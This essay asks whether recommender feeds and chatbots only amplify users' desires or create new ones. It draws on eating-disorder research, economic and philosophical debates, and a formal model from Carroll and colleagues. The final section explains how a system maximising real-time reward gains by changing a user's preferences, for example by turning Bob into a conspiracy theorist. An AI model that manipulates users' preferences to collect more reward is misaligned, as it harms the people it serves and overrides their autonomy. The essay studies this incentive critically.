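# Amplifying or Creating Desires: Responsibility for Harm from Optimizing Systems

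## The claim that AI only amplifies what people already want

The amplification claim holds that AI systems only strengthen desires people already have. Companies, commentators and some scholars conclude from it that when a video feed or a chatbot leads to harm, the blame lies mainly with the user, or with the society that shaped the user. Companies now use versions of the claim as a defence in court. John Kenneth Galbraith and Friedrich Hayek had a similar dispute over advertising around 1960. The claim also matters to engineers, since a developer who thinks desires already exist and only need to be found will probably build AI to satisfy them.

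In a typical dispute, a teenager watches a few diet videos, her feed fills with more extreme ones, and she starts skipping meals. Her parents blame the feed, and the company answers that the feed only showed her what she wanted.

In October 2025, Deccan Chronicle's *Instagram Shows More ‘Eating Disorder Adjacent’ Content to Vulnerable Teens* carried a Reuters account of internal research by Meta, Instagram's owner. Meta surveyed 1,149 teenagers during the 2023–24 school year, then manually reviewed a sample of what they had seen on Instagram over three months. "Eating disorder adjacent" posts made up 10.5% of what was seen by the 223 teenagers who often felt bad about their bodies after using Instagram, compared with 3.3% for the others. Meta's researchers wrote that they could not establish the direction of causation, and that unhappy teenagers might be seeking the posts out. Jenny Radesky,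 a pediatrics professor who reviewed the study for Reuters, leaned against that explanation because much of what people see on social media comes from the feed rather than from search.

The company had faced a similar accusation in 2021, after The Wall Street Journal quoted an internal slide on which researchers had written that Instagram worsened body image for one in three teenage girls. Facebook's *What Our Research Really Says About Teen Well-Being and Instagram* (2021) narrowed the figure to girls who already reported body image problems. The correction implies that these girls' problems came before Instagram, but a third of them still thought Instagram had made the problems worse.

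### What the words mean

*Amplification* means increasing the strength, frequency or reach of a desire a person already has. *Origination* means creating a desire or a ranking that the person did not have and would not otherwise have developed.

An *optimizing system* selects its outputs to raise a measured score. One common kind is the *recommender*, software that chooses and orders the items in a feed. Its score usually measures some form of *engagement*, such as clicks, likes, replies or time spent. Griffiths, Hondrogiannis and Brittain (2026), in *TikTok and Eating Disorders*, describe how this works on TikTok. The app opens directly onto a full-screen video, and users swipe to see the next one. TikTok records likes, comments, shares, watch time, replays, pauses and the speed of each swipe. Because videos last about 30 seconds on average, the recommender gets frequent feedback and can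 refine its predictions quickly.

Developers train chatbots to optimize for a different score, human approval. After a first round of training on text, they collect human ratings, often by asking people which of two answers they like better. They then fit a second model to predict those ratings and adjust the chatbot so that its answers get higher predicted ratings.

Four more words need separating, because the company's answer to the parents runs them together:

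- A *choice* is a single act, such as letting a video play to the end.
- A *belief* is something the teenager takes to be true, for instance that skipping breakfast is healthy.
- A *desire* is a motive of a certain strength, such as wanting to be thinner.
- A *preference* is a ranking of options or outcomes: she would sooner lose weight than eat dinner with her friends. It rests on her desires and beliefs together.

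A recommender records what a user chose, and "she wanted it" is an inference from those choices that can be wrong. She might have kept watching out of alarm. Morbid curiosity was one of the themes in *'Falling down the rabbit hole'* (Parnell, Hunt and colleagues, 2025), which reports interviews with 17 young people who had experienced disordered eating. She might also have picked up a false belief about food without any change in her desires.

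Some evidence points to a gap between what users deliberately ask for and what they get. *Does TikTok contribute to eating disorders?* (Griffiths, Harris and colleagues, 2024) analysed 1.03 million videos that TikTok delivered over a month to 42 people with eating disorders and 49 without. The people with eating disorders were only slightly more likely to engage actively with dieting videos, but TikTok was much more likely to show them such videos. According to the 2026 review by Griffiths and colleagues, this is probably because the recommender responds more to passive signals, such as watch time, than to likes.

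A defender of the company can argue that watch time is a better measure of what people want, since people "like" what they wish they enjoyed and watch what they really enjoy. That must be true some of the time, but it fits badly with the accounts in Loughborough University's *New research shows social media algorithms can both harm and help people*. The 31 British adults in the study, all with current or past eating disorders, had looked for material on recovery and described being drawn into cycles of weight-loss and beauty posts. They wanted to get well, and a few extra seconds of watching don't show that this desire was less real than the one the feed detected.

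### Who makes the claim

The most developed version of this claim comes from Kentaro Toyama, a computer scientist and critic of the technology industry. He helped to start Microsoft's research laboratory in India and worked there on more than 50 projects meant to reduce poverty with digital tools, most of which achieved nothing beyond research papers. In *Technology as Amplifier in International Development* (2011), he explained this by arguing that technology multiplies human intent and capacity, whereas enthusiasts had assumed its effect was additive. If the effect were additive, a village would be better off with a computer than without one. If it is multiplicative, the computer brings almost no benefit where skill or motivation is close to zero, and it makes the result worse where intentions are bad.

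Toyama imagines giving a university researcher and a very poor farmer the same internet-connected computer for 24 hours and asking each to raise money for charity. The researcher would raise far more, and since the machines are identical, the difference must come from the people. People differ in motivation as well as capacity. When aid agencies put computers into villages for education and farming advice, surveys found young men mostly using them for games, films and adult content.

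By the 2015 book *Geek Heresy*, this idea had become the "law of amplification". Newport quotes it in *Some Insights from a Geek's Heresy* as "technology amplifies people's capacities in the direction of their intentions".

Toyama aimed the law at people who thought cheap laptops would fix schools. It was not meant to defend technology companies, and three points in the 2011 paper make it hard to use that way. First, Toyama denies blaming the victim and says that motivation depends heavily on upbringing and environment. Second, the paper cites studies in which television shifted social attitudes in rural areas, which looks like more than amplifying existing ones. Third, Toyama includes producers' intentions, so the technology that companies build also amplifies their desire for profit. Applied to the diet videos, the law covers at least two motives, the teenager's wish to be thin and the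 company's wish to keep her watching.

It is also unclear how far Toyama's law applies beyond its main cases, which were village computers, television and mobile phones. None of these selects items for each person in order to raise a score. A recommender does, so it pursues a goal set by its operator rather than simply going where its user directs it. Toyama has nonetheless extended the law to AI. The University of Michigan School of Information's *Toyama* (2023) quotes examples such as ChatGPT helping honest writers to brainstorm and bad students to cheat. It also quotes the conclusion that the problem is less the technology than "the underlying human forces", which law, culture and social norms must change.

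Nick Clegg, a former British deputy prime minister, set out Facebook's version of the claim while in charge of its global affairs. In *You and the Algorithm: It Takes Two to Tango*, Clegg (2021) objected to films and books that portray people as "powerless victims, robbed of their free will", and presented the feed as something users and software make together. City AM's *Nick Clegg defends Facebook algorithms as platform revamps news feed* quoted his line that "we need to look at ourselves in the mirror" and give up the comfort of thinking that machines have simply manipulated us.

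In an interview for Platformer's *Nick Clegg tries to reset the conversation*, Clegg also argued that advertisers dislike appearing next to incendiary posts, and that a company that wants its users to stay for 10 or 20 years gains little from holding them for an extra 10 or 20 minutes. He cited research on political polarization in nine countries over 40 years, which found that in many of them polarization began before social media or stayed flat as social media use grew. Clegg conceded that "of course" social media plays a part.

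Clegg was arguing against the idea that users have no agency at all, and one can reject that idea while still thinking that the feed changes what people want. Andrew Chen, a researcher at the University of Auckland, made roughly this point to the New Zealand broadcaster RNZ (2021), saying that if the feed is a mirror, it is a funhouse mirror that distorts whatever the user shows it. A critic writing in Tech Policy Press instead challenged the assumption that users are free and informed, calling it a myth.

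In *Right-Wing YouTube*, the political scientists Munger and Phillips (2022) argue more carefully that YouTube's main effect was to connect an existing audience with videos that no television channel would have shown it. Many journalists in the late 2010s had instead held that YouTube's recommender was turning moderate viewers into extremists. Munger and Phillips's explanation is based on supply and demand. On the supply side, video had become very cheap to make, viewers could pay creators directly, and recommendations gave fringe channels a chance to find an audience. Demand came from people whom unemployment, isolation and distrust of institutions had already made receptive.

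Munger and Phillips's data show that viewing of far-right videos peaked in 2017, well before YouTube changed its algorithm in January 2019 to demote them, so that change did not start the decline. We can infer little from this timing about where the viewers' tastes came from, and Munger and Phillips say it is hard to separate the influence of earlier circumstances from the persuasive effect of the videos.

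Their wording also became more cautious. In a passage of the 2019 working paper that Horta Ribeiro (2019) quotes, they wrote that "the audience already existed". In the published version, they called it premature to discuss radicalization without considering the ways such an audience "could have already existed". They added that the real danger lies in communities of creators and committed viewers who do more than find each other, because they "mutually create and reinforce" radical canons. In *The YouTube Apparatus*, Munger (2024) later put audience measurement at the centre of the framework, in which creators see counts of likes and views and adapt what they make, so supply and demand are not independent.

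Mark Zuckerberg has given the plainest recent statement of this claim about AI. In April 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Meta's chief executive how to keep people's relationships with AI friends and therapists healthy. Zuckerberg answered that people "know what's valuable in their lives", and that when an observer thinks a habit is bad but the user finds it valuable, the user is usually right. He added that the average American has fewer than three friends and "demand" for about 15, and that AI companions would meet some of that demand. Patel was sympathetic but doubted that TikTok users would say they were happy with the time they spend there. Justin McLeod, who runs the dating app Hinge, was harsher, and according to Fortune (2025) likened AI friends to fatty food, which people also want.

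David Sacks, an investor and at the time an adviser to President Trump, made a related argument in August 2025 about "AI psychosis", the popular name for delusions that seem to grow in long conversations with chatbots. Gizmodo's *All-In Podcast Boys Poke Fun at Uber Founder’s ‘AI Psychosis’* reports that Sacks called it a moral panic like the earlier one over social media. He accepted that the United States had a mental health crisis but denied that AI was at fault. His claim is about illness more than desire, but it also holds that the problem existed before people used the AI.

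### The argument in four premises

Put together, these statements suggest an argument:

1. The desire behind the harm existed before the person used the system.
2. The system only raised the strength or reach of that desire.
3. Whoever only amplifies a desire bears little or no responsibility for the harm.
4. Since desires are given, serving them is the right target for AI.

If all four hold, the teenager or the culture around her is mainly to blame for her illness, and the company should keep building systems that find out what people want and supply it.

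None of the people above defends the whole argument. Munger and Phillips offer something like the first two premises as a hypothesis about one platform, and draw no conclusion about blame. Sacks combines the first with a version of the third. Zuckerberg relies on the first and the fourth. Clegg comes close to the first two on polarization, but also wrote that companies must design their products responsibly. Toyama accepts the first two as a general rule and flatly rejects the fourth. "Getting everything we want is not a good thing", Toyama told the University of Michigan's Noor Hindi (2026), in *Are we doomed by AI?*

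### A weak and a strong reading

The first two premises can be read in a weak or a strong sense. In the weak sense, existing desires are always among the causes of the harm. In the strong sense, the system creates no new desires. Without it, the person would still have the same desires, only weaker or with fewer chances to act on them.

The weak reading is almost certainly true, but it is true of nearly every kind of influence. A diet video will not hold the attention of somewho cares nothing about bodies, food, health or other people's opinion. Similarly, a swindler relies on the victim's existing wish for money, and a cult recruiter on an existing wish to belong, yet nobody thinks this shifts most of the blame onto the victim. The weak reading therefore does not support the third premise. It does not support the fourth either, because if a system can add new desires to existing ones, then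 desires are not given, and a developer who sets out to serve them may end up serving desires the system created.

Only the strong reading could support that conclusion, and most of the evidence people cite for the claim supports the weak one. Meta's researchers raised the possibility that some teenagers seek out body-focused posts, and Zuckerberg's figures suggest that people want more friends than they have. Even if both are right, an existing desire doesn't rule out the system creating new ones. The Zuckerberg case also depends on describing the desire very broadly. Wanting company is old and nearly universal, but wanting to spend the evening with one particular chatbot is neither, and the dispute is over whether the second desire is just a new form of the first.

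Even the strong reading needs a further condition. Suppose, for illustration, that the teenager wants to recover with a strength of 5 and wants to be thin with a strength of 3. A system that doubles both desires leaves recovery ahead, 10 to 6, but one that doubles only the wish to be thin puts thinness ahead, 6 to 5. The second system has added no desire, yet she now wants to be thin more than she wants to recover. This is *selective amplification*: strengthening some of a person's desires and not others, so that the system determines which one dominates. The strong reading therefore supports the usual conclusions only if the system leaves her ranking of desires unchanged, as well as her list of them. That is a lot to assume about a recommender that promotes whatever holds her attention longest.

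## What it takes to create a preference

A company that says its feed only amplified a teenager's wish to be thin is denying that the feed created the wish. To check this, we need to know what creating a wish would involve. A system can affect a desire in at least four ways:

- It can *activate* a dormant desire. A man who likes swimming but hasn't thought about it since August sees a video of a lake and wants to swim. The feeling fades when he puts the phone down.
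- It can *strengthen* a desire, so that he wants to swim more, and more often, even when no video is playing.
- It can *direct* a general desire to a particular object. A thirsty woman sees an advertisement and now wants one brand of lemonade, though water would have done.
- It can *originate* a desire. Someone who has never heard a cello, and would not otherwise have come across one, hears a recording and wants to learn to play.

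Activation and strengthening are both forms of amplification. Directing is harder to classify. The lemonade company will call it amplification because the woman was already thirsty, while a critic will call it origination because she had no wish for that brand before. Both are partly right. She has no new basic motive, but she now ranks this lemonade above water, and a preference is a ranking. If the lemonade makes her ill, her thirst alone does not adequately explain why she drank it.

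### The redescription problem

One can describe almost any new desire as a form of an older, more general one. The desires for status, company and novelty together cover most of what people want. Even the cello, which looks like a clear case of origination, can be described this way, because the listener always liked beautiful sounds. Similarly, a gambler's craving can be called a form of the wish for excitement, and a teenager's wish to skip meals a form of the wish to be accepted.

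Described this way, the first premise of the amplification argument is true no matter what the system did, so we learn nothing about the system from it.

Critics can cheat the opposite way, by describing desires too narrowly. Nobody wanted to see a particular 30-second video before it existed, so if desires are described that narrowly, every video creates a new one. Calling a desire "created" is then as uninformative as calling it "already there" when desires are described too broadly.

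One way to choose how to describe the desire is to ask which desire is specific enough to explain the harm. The wish to be accepted leads most teenagers to clothes, sport or friends, so explaining why one stopped eating takes a more specific desire, such as a wish to be dangerously thin. Some teenagers had that wish before they opened the app, and others presumably didn't. In other cases the general description is the right one. If the harm is that someone watches videos until four in the morning, the relevant desire may be the wish for entertainment, and the system may only have strengthened it.

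### Could tastes be fixed?

Economists have a more rigorous version of redescription. In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, Stigler and Becker (1977) proposed that tastes neither change capriciously nor differ much between people. They compared tastes to the Rocky Mountains, which will be there next year and are the same for everyone. If they were right, neither advertising nor addiction ever creates a basic desire.

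Their method is to change what the tastes are for. In their theory, a household doesn't want market goods as such. It combines goods with time, skill and knowledge to produce the things it does want, which they call commodities. Music appreciation, euphoria and social distinction are examples. In symbols:

U = U(Z₁, …, Zₘ), where each Zᵢ = fᵢ(goods, time, skills, other inputs)

Here U is the household's satisfaction and each Z is a commodity. The function U stays the same throughout, but the cost to the household of producing each commodity changes. Economists call this cost the commodity's shadow price.

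Stigler and Becker say that someone listens to more and more classical music because listening builds skill, a kind of capital, rather than because the taste grows with exposure, as the usual explanation has it. With more skill, the listener needs less time to get the same appreciation, and so consumes more of it. Heroin has the opposite effect, because each dose reduces the user's capacity for later euphoria. Each unit of euphoria then takes more heroin, so the user gets less euphoria. Heroin use still rises if the user's demand for euphoria hardly responds to this change.

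Stigler and Becker treat advertising in the same way. In the simplest version, Z = g × x, where Z is the amount of the commodity, x is the amount of the product, and g is how much of the commodity the buyer believes each unit of the product provides. The shadow price of the commodity is then the product's price divided by g. Suppose a boy thinks a $60 pair of trainers gives him two units of prestige, at $30 a unit. After an advertising campaign he thinks the same pair gives him three, so the price of prestige falls to $20. He buys more trainers, although he wants prestige as much as before. Stigler and Becker allow that his new belief may be false. Becker later worked on advertising with Kevin Murphy. According to Chicago Booth's *Accounting for Tastes*, they treated advertisements as complements to products, roughly as butter is a complement to bread.

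The theory does explain some things well. When a society changes permanently, for example, the young change their habits more than the old. Stigler and Becker explain this by pointing out that old people have more skills suited to the old ways and fewer years to benefit from learning new ones, so they don't need to assume that old people are more stubborn. The theory also discourages economists from saying "tastes changed" whenever they have no other explanation.

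Stigler and Becker's theory gives much less help to a company defending its feed. They admit that their thesis cannot be proved directly, and even call it trivial, since it merely tells economists to apply standard economic reasoning as widely as possible. They also say they would welcome an explanation of why some people become addicted to alcohol and others to Mozart. The parents of an ill teenager want to know something similar. Two girls may both want approval, yet one takes up the guitar and the other develops an eating disorder. The theory can be used to describe this as a difference in the capital each has built up, but we can then ask who supplied the experiences that built it, which raises the same question about responsibility that we had asked about desire.

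An economist can generally describe a change in behaviour either as a change in the utility function U or as a change in something U depends on, and no observation can determine which description to use. The assumption that tastes are fixed is therefore a modelling convention, but the amplification claim depends on its being true of people.

### Galbraith and Hayek

Stigler and Becker were arguing against John Kenneth Galbraith, an economist who thought that businesses create desires along with their products. *The Dependence Effect*, a chapter of his book *The Affluent Society* (Galbraith, 1958), attacks the idea that rich countries urgently need to produce more goods. Economists defended growth by saying that it satisfied people's wants. Galbraith answered that this defence fails if production also creates the wants. He thought production does so passively, when people copy what their neighbours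 buy, and actively, through advertising, whose main function he took to be creating new wants.

Galbraith imagined a man whom demons attack every morning, filling him with a passion for silk shirts one day and kitchenware the next. It would be kind to find him some shirts. But if the man had raised the demons himself, and satisfying them only stirred them up further, he might be better off with fewer demons. Galbraith objected only to wants created by the process that satisfies them, not to wants with strange or even immoral origins. The same worry applies to a recommender that changes what users want while measuring it.

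Friedrich Hayek, an economist and defender of free markets, replied in a 1961 essay, "The Non Sequitur of the 'Dependence Effect'", now available in the Mises Institute's *Hayek for the 21st Century* (2025). He agreed that production creates wants. He thought the only innate ones are probably food, shelter and sex, and that people learn to want everything else by seeing others enjoy it. But he denied that learned wants are therefore unimportant, since that would make almost everything in civilization unimportant. Nobody would want novels if no one had written any, and Hayek had learned his own taste for Jane Austen from others. Schools even employ writers to give children a taste for literature.

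Hayek also objected that Galbraith blurred the difference between influencing wants and determining them. Every producer tries to make people want its product, but its rivals do the same for theirs, and consumers also watch one another. Producers' combined, uncoordinated efforts are only one part of the environment that shapes tastes, so no single producer can determine what a particular consumer will want. Hayek conceded that Galbraith's conclusions would have some validity if a producer could "deliberately determine" this, but he thought none could.

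Hayek's reply refutes the idea that a desire is worthless, or a company at fault, merely because the desire came from outside the person. English lessons also give people desires they would not otherwise have had, so anyone who objects to a feed only because it does this must object to English lessons too.

Hayek's reply to Galbraith shows that learned wants can be valuable, but some may still be bad for the people who have them. Applied to cigarettes instead of novels, his argument shows only that we can't dismiss the wish to smoke just because people learn it. Hayek also doesn't support the premise that desires are given, since he insists that almost none of them are. Anyone who quotes him against Galbraith to defend the amplification claim therefore gives up a large part of that claim.

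Hayek also claimed that no producer can determine anyone's wants. He was writing about firms that showed everybody the same advertisement and waited for the sales figures. A recommender adjusts to each user separately, within seconds. Friends, schools and rival apps still influence its users, so the protection Hayek described hasn't disappeared, but he gave no reason to think it is as strong here. Experiments are needed to measure how much control the operator has.

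### Arrington and Crisp

Hayek left it unclear when outside influence goes too far. Two philosophers later argued about this in terms of autonomy, roughly a person's control over their own desires and choices.

Arrington (1982) defended advertising in *Advertising and Behavior Control*. In his example, a commercial for the hair dye Grecian Formula 16 gives a man a sudden desire to look young again. Arrington agreed with Hayek that a desire can come from a commercial and still be the man's own. Following the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, he counted a desire as someone's own if they want to have it. A kleptomaniac's urge to steal often fails this condition because the kleptomaniac would like to be rid of it. Arrington thought most desires from advertising meet it, and his evidence was that he often bought the same products again without regret.

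He also argued that advertisers don't control their customers, an argument very close to the amplification claim. In his analysis, one person controls another's act only if they intend the act, their intention causes it, and they intend to ensure that all its necessary conditions are met. A brainwasher does all this, whereas a teacher leaves something to the pupil's own interests. Advertisers rely on customers' existing wishes for youth, power or adventure, so in his view they only influence people.

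In *Persuasive Advertising, Autonomy, and the Creation of Desire*, Crisp (1987) answered with a thought experiment. An evil genius has put electrodes in your brain and wants you to dance a jig. He can't create the motive from nothing, so he links your existing unconscious desire for power to dancing. You dance, and believe you are doing it because you enjoy dancing. The genius has not supplied all the necessary conditions for your dancing, since the desire for power was yours, so on Arrington's analysis he does not control you, which is very hard to believe. The example also works against the amplification claim, because it shows that someone can take over your behaviour by using a desire you already have.

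Crisp thought repeat purchases were poor evidence too, because they might only show that the advertising was extremely effective. The same doubt applies when a company cites users returning to its app every day.

Crisp proposed that people are under someone's control when that person causes them to act for reasons they could not accept as good. A student can learn that her beliefs came from her education and still hold them, but a victim of brainwashing could not keep his beliefs once he accepted the true explanation of them. Crisp added that most people strongly desire not to be manipulated without their knowledge and for no good reason. He counted subliminal messages, constant repetition, and images that link a product to unconscious wishes for sex or status as persuasive advertising, and concluded that all persuasive advertising overrides autonomy.

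Crisp made the stronger argument about control, but his conclusion is too sweeping. It depends on persuasive advertising being so powerful that it removes the possibility of deciding, and he offered little evidence for that. His main real-world example was a New Jersey cinema that supposedly sold more ice cream after flashing hidden messages on the screen, a story that psychologists now generally treat as a hoax. In *Autonomy and Manipulation*, Aylsworth raises a different objection, that people can welcome some manipulation, as when a benevolent neuroscientist helps someone carry out a plan to drink more tea. He takes from the philosopher John Christman the view that a desire is autonomous if the person did not resist, or would not have resisted, the process that produced it.

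### Three tests of origination

These disputes suggest three ways to tell whether a system created a preference. All three are useful, and all three have counterexamples.

The *removal test* is whether the preference would have arisen without the system. It can separate some desires from others because it compares two worlds that differ in only one respect. Without a certain hair dye commercial, for example, a man would still want shelter but might never want the dye. Arrington dismissed a similar argument as empty because we would all want different things in a different world, and nobody would want shelter in a tropical paradise, but that objection overlooks how little the test changes. The test does fail when something else would have produced the same preference. Suppose two rival apps would each have given a boy the same craving for online betting, and he happens to use one of them.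 Without that app, he would have used the other and developed the same craving, yet the craving is new and an app produced it. The result depends on the baseline, which is what we assume he would have been doing instead.

Under the *objective test*, a system creates a preference if the preference's content varies with the system's objective, so that the user would end up wanting something else if the operator scored the system on something else. This checks for the deliberate determination that Hayek thought impossible. But the test also counts ordinary steering as creating a preference. A waiter whose manager tells him to push the fish on Monday and the lamb on Tuesday will sell more of each on its day, to diners who have always liked both. He has activated or directed their desires without giving them new ones. The test can also miss real origination, since a playlist that picks songs at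 random has no objective but might give someone a lifelong love of bagpipe music.

The *endorsement test* treats a person's rejection of a preference, after learning how it came about, as a sign that the preference was imposed. Ashton and Franklin (2022) give a counterexample in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, though they were not discussing this test. One of them dislikes mushrooms and wishes he liked them. If a recommender served him mushroom recipes until the dislike wore off, it would have created a preference that he would happily keep. The kleptomaniac is a counterexample in the other direction, since someone can reject an urge that no company helped create.

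So endorsement separates welcome preferences from unwelcome ones, but not new ones from old. Ashton and Franklin argue that we also need to know whether people endorse a change, because causal analysis alone cannot tell a welcome change from manipulation. They recognize that even this test could fail, since a recommender could change what people want to want, and those people would then approve of the result. Aylsworth reports that Richard Lippke made a similar complaint about advertising, which he thought encourages people to accept a whole consumer way of life. Someone who has accepted it will probably approve of the desires that come with it.

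The table applies the tests to four familiar cases.

| Source of the preference | Removal: would it be absent otherwise? | Objective: does it vary with the goal? | Endorsement: does the person reject it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Music teacher | Often | Yes, pupils tend to like what they study | Rarely |
| Slot machine | Yes for the urge to play it, no for the wish to win money | Partly, since the operator designs it to keep people playing | Often, among people who can't stop |
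| Friend's recommendation | Sometimes | Usually no | Rarely, unless the friend was paid |
| Engagement feed | Depends on the user and the baseline | Yes for what it shows, uncertain for what users come to want | Mixed |

The music teacher may create a preference by both the removal test and the objective test. A teacher who loves Bach and one who loves jazz will produce pupils with different tastes. We don't mind this, because the pupils are usually glad of it afterwards, and perhaps also because the teacher's aim is connected to their good. So the fact that someone created a preference doesn't show that they did something wrong.

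The slot machine raises the redescription problem again. The operator can truthfully say that people have always liked money and excitement, but the harm comes from an urge to keep feeding coins into this machine, which nobody is born with. On Stigler and Becker's account, the player would have a stable taste for thrills and a falling capacity to get them. Many casual players know the odds and don't mind losing a little, so the endorsement test will give different results for different players of the same machine.

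A friend who recommends a book usually has no score to raise, and will drop the subject if you look bored. If the publisher turned out to be paying the friend for each sale, most people would feel differently about the recommendation, even if they enjoyed the book. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) point out in *Recognising the importance of preference change* that people have preferences about how their preferences change, as well as about which ones they end up with, so you can be glad to have a taste and still object to how somebody gave it to you.

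The engagement feed is the hardest case, because one feed affects different people differently. If a user already followed ten diet accounts, the feed may only have amplified an existing desire. Another user may have first become interested in dieting through the feed. Behaviour can also come before preference, as Franklin and colleagues note, so someone who watches a few clips out of boredom may come to like the subject. Users also differ in whether they endorse the preferences they end up with. Many enjoy a hobby they found through a feed, but the British adults who went looking for recovery videos and got weight-loss posts would presumably reject any resulting wish to diet.

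When the removal test and the objective test both point to the system, we can reasonably say that the system created the preference, as long as we describe the preference at the level that explains the harm. The endorsement test then helps show whether the person has a complaint.

### How amplification can produce a new preference

Selective amplification can create a preference even when each step only strengthens a desire the person already has. Suppose a girl has three interests: guitar (strength 3), football (strength 3), and dieting (strength 2). She might use either of two feeds. One is optimized for comments, and guitar videos get the most. The other is optimized for minutes watched, and diet videos hold her attention longest. Each feed shows her more of whichever topic scores best. Suppose this doubles her interest in that topic every week.

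| | Feed scored on comments (guitar, football, dieting) | Feed scored on minutes (guitar, football, dieting) |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 3, 3, 2 | 3, 3, 2 |
| After week 1 | 6, 3, 2 | 3, 3, 4 |
| After week 2 | 12, 3, 2 | 3, 3, 8 |
| After week 3 | 24, 3, 2 | 3, 3, 16 |

In any given week, either company could truthfully say that it had only strengthened an interest she already had. Yet after three weeks, she cares most about the guitar if she used the first feed and about dieting if she used the second. Neither feed has given her a new interest, but her ranking now depends on which score the company chose to raise. By repeatedly amplifying an existing interest, the second feed has originated a preference for dieting over guitar and football. She did not have this preference before and, if her interests would otherwise have stayed the same, would not have formed it without the feed.

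The steps don't have to be large. If the second feed raised her interest in dieting by only 10% a week, it would reach about 2.9 after four weeks and overtake the others at about 3.2 after five. No single week's change would look alarming to her, her parents or an engineer at the company.

The girl's own interests still limit which ones can become dominant. In this model, an interest of zero stays at zero however often the feed doubles it, as Toyama's multiplicative law would predict. Among the interests she already has, the objective determines which one becomes dominant.

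A defender of the company can fairly object that interests don't double every week. People get bored, and friends and school also draw their attention. If a third week of diet videos bored her, the feed would have to show her something else to keep her watching, and her ranking might hardly change.

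## Defining and measuring a system's influence on preferences

In the example of the two feeds, we assumed that the girl's interests would have stayed the same without a feed. We can't check this directly, because we can't watch the same girl grow up both with the feed and without it. To say how much of her interest in dieting came from the feed, we need a precise definition of influence and a way to estimate what she would have wanted otherwise.

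### A model in which preferences can change

Engineers often describe a system that acts step by step as a *Markov decision process*. It has a set of situations S, a set of actions A, a transition rule T that gives the probability of each next situation, and a reward function R that scores each step. A *policy* π is a rule for choosing actions. The best policy collects the most reward over H steps, where H is the *horizon*. Because the reward function is fixed, this model does not account for a user whose preferences change.

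Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, let it change. Their *dynamic-reward Markov decision process* is

M = ⟨S, Θ, A, T, R_θ⟩

Here θ is the person's state of mind, Θ is the set of states of mind the person could reach, and R_θ gives the scores the person would assign from state of mind θ. The transition rule becomes T(sₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁ | sₜ, θₜ, aₜ), which gives the probability of each combination of situation and state of mind at the next step, given the situation s, the state of mind θ and the system's action a at step t. The system's actions can therefore change how the person scores things later.

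θ covers more than preferences. Carroll and colleagues include beliefs, moods and anything else that affects how a person scores an action, since current methods for learning what people want can't separate these things. A measured change in the teenager's θ could be a new false belief about food and not a new desire.

Influence then needs a comparison. Let ξ be the path of the person's states of mind over time (θ₀, θ₁, θ₂ and so on), and let π₀ be the *inaction policy*, under which the system does nothing. The *natural reward evolution* is P(ξ | π₀), the probability of each path when the system is inactive. A policy π influences the person if

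P(ξ | π) ≠ P(ξ | π₀)

An objective creates an *influence incentive* if every policy that scores best on it influences the person in this sense.

This definition does not distinguish amplification from origination. A feed that raises a girl's interest in dieting from 2 to 2.2 has influenced her, and so has one that makes dieting her main interest. A company that says its feed "only amplified" a desire has therefore admitted to influence. To find out whether the feed also created a preference, we have to check whether her ranking differs between the paths.

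### Bob and the conspiracy theories

Carroll and colleagues give the example of Bob. At each step an AI system can leave him alone or show him conspiracy theories. Showing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and leaving him alone returns him to his original views. He scores the two actions as follows:

| | System leaves him alone | System shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Bob with his original views | 10 | −100 |
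| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

Suppose the system adds up the scores Bob gives at the time, whatever his views are by then. Carroll and colleagues call this the *real-time reward*:

U = R_θ₀(step 0) + R_θ₁(step 1) + … up to step H − 1

They argue that recommenders trained by reinforcement learning, which uses trial and error to maximize total reward over time, have roughly this objective, because each click depends on the user's state of mind at that moment.

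Bob starts with his original views, so his first exposure to conspiracy theories yields −100. His views have changed by the next step, so each later exposure yields 100. Over H steps, always showing him conspiracy theories yields a total of −100 + 100(H − 1), while leaving him alone yields 10H.

| Horizon H | Always show | Always leave alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 | 10 |
| 2 | 0 | 20 |
| 3 | 100 | 30 |
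| 4 | 200 | 40 |

From the third step on, turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist is the better plan, so the objective creates an influence incentive.

The 100 points at H = 3 combine scores from two different Bobs. The original Bob would have scored the three exposures at −300 in total. The objective lets the system offset his objection by changing him into someone who doesn't object.

Even if Bob hated the idea enough to set the first penalty at 1,000 instead of 100, influence would still score higher from the thirteenth step on. Carroll and colleagues add that if the original Bob may lower his scores to protect himself, the conspiracy-theorist Bob may raise his in response, and this can continue indefinitely.

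Suppose Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. She hates the nudge when she is tired and loves it once she is energized. Many people would want the trainer to nudge her, yet her case is mathematically identical to Bob's, and both of them are happy with the change afterwards. The definition can therefore detect influence, but we need further information to judge whether the influence was bad.

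### When changing the person pays

Bob's case is invented, but Carroll and colleagues prove a theorem about a whole class of such cases. In each, the person has two possible states of mind, the original θᴬ and the changed θᴮ, and nothing happens by chance. The system can permanently change the person from θᴬ to θᴮ by taking one particular action in a situation it can reach.

Let r̄(π, s, θ) be the average real-time reward per step that policy π earns in the long run, starting from situation s and state of mind θ. Let s₀ be the starting situation and sᴮ the situation just after the change. Their Theorem 1 says that if some policy π satisfies

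r̄(π, sᴮ, θᴮ) − max r̄(σ, s₀, θᴬ) > ε

where σ ranges over the policies that never change the person and ε is a positive number, then the real-time objective creates an influence incentive once the horizon is long enough. In words, if the changed person can yield more reward per step than the original person ever could, a system that plans far enough ahead does best by changing the person.

The proof works because the change lowers the system's reward once but raises it at every later step. If Bob's change were permanent, as the theorem requires, the first exposure would earn 110 points less than leaving him alone (−100 instead of 10), and each later step would earn 90 more (100 instead of 10). Two later steps would be enough to make up the loss.

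The condition doesn't depend on how strongly the original person objects. A stronger objection lengthens the horizon at which influence becomes worthwhile, but no finite objection prevents it.

The theorem is still only conditional. It doesn't establish whether changed users are more rewarding to a given company, or whether a given system would discover how to change them. It also doesn't cover people who change back when they get bored. For them, the long-run average reward may be higher if the system leaves their interests unchanged.

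### Shorter and longer horizons

Making a system look only one step ahead can remove one incentive to influence people but create another. The theorem seems to suggest this as an easy remedy, since at H = 1 the system leaves Bob alone. Carroll and colleagues use clickbait to show how a short horizon can create an incentive. A misleading headline gets an immediate click, but the reader then becomes disillusioned and engages less with everything that follows.

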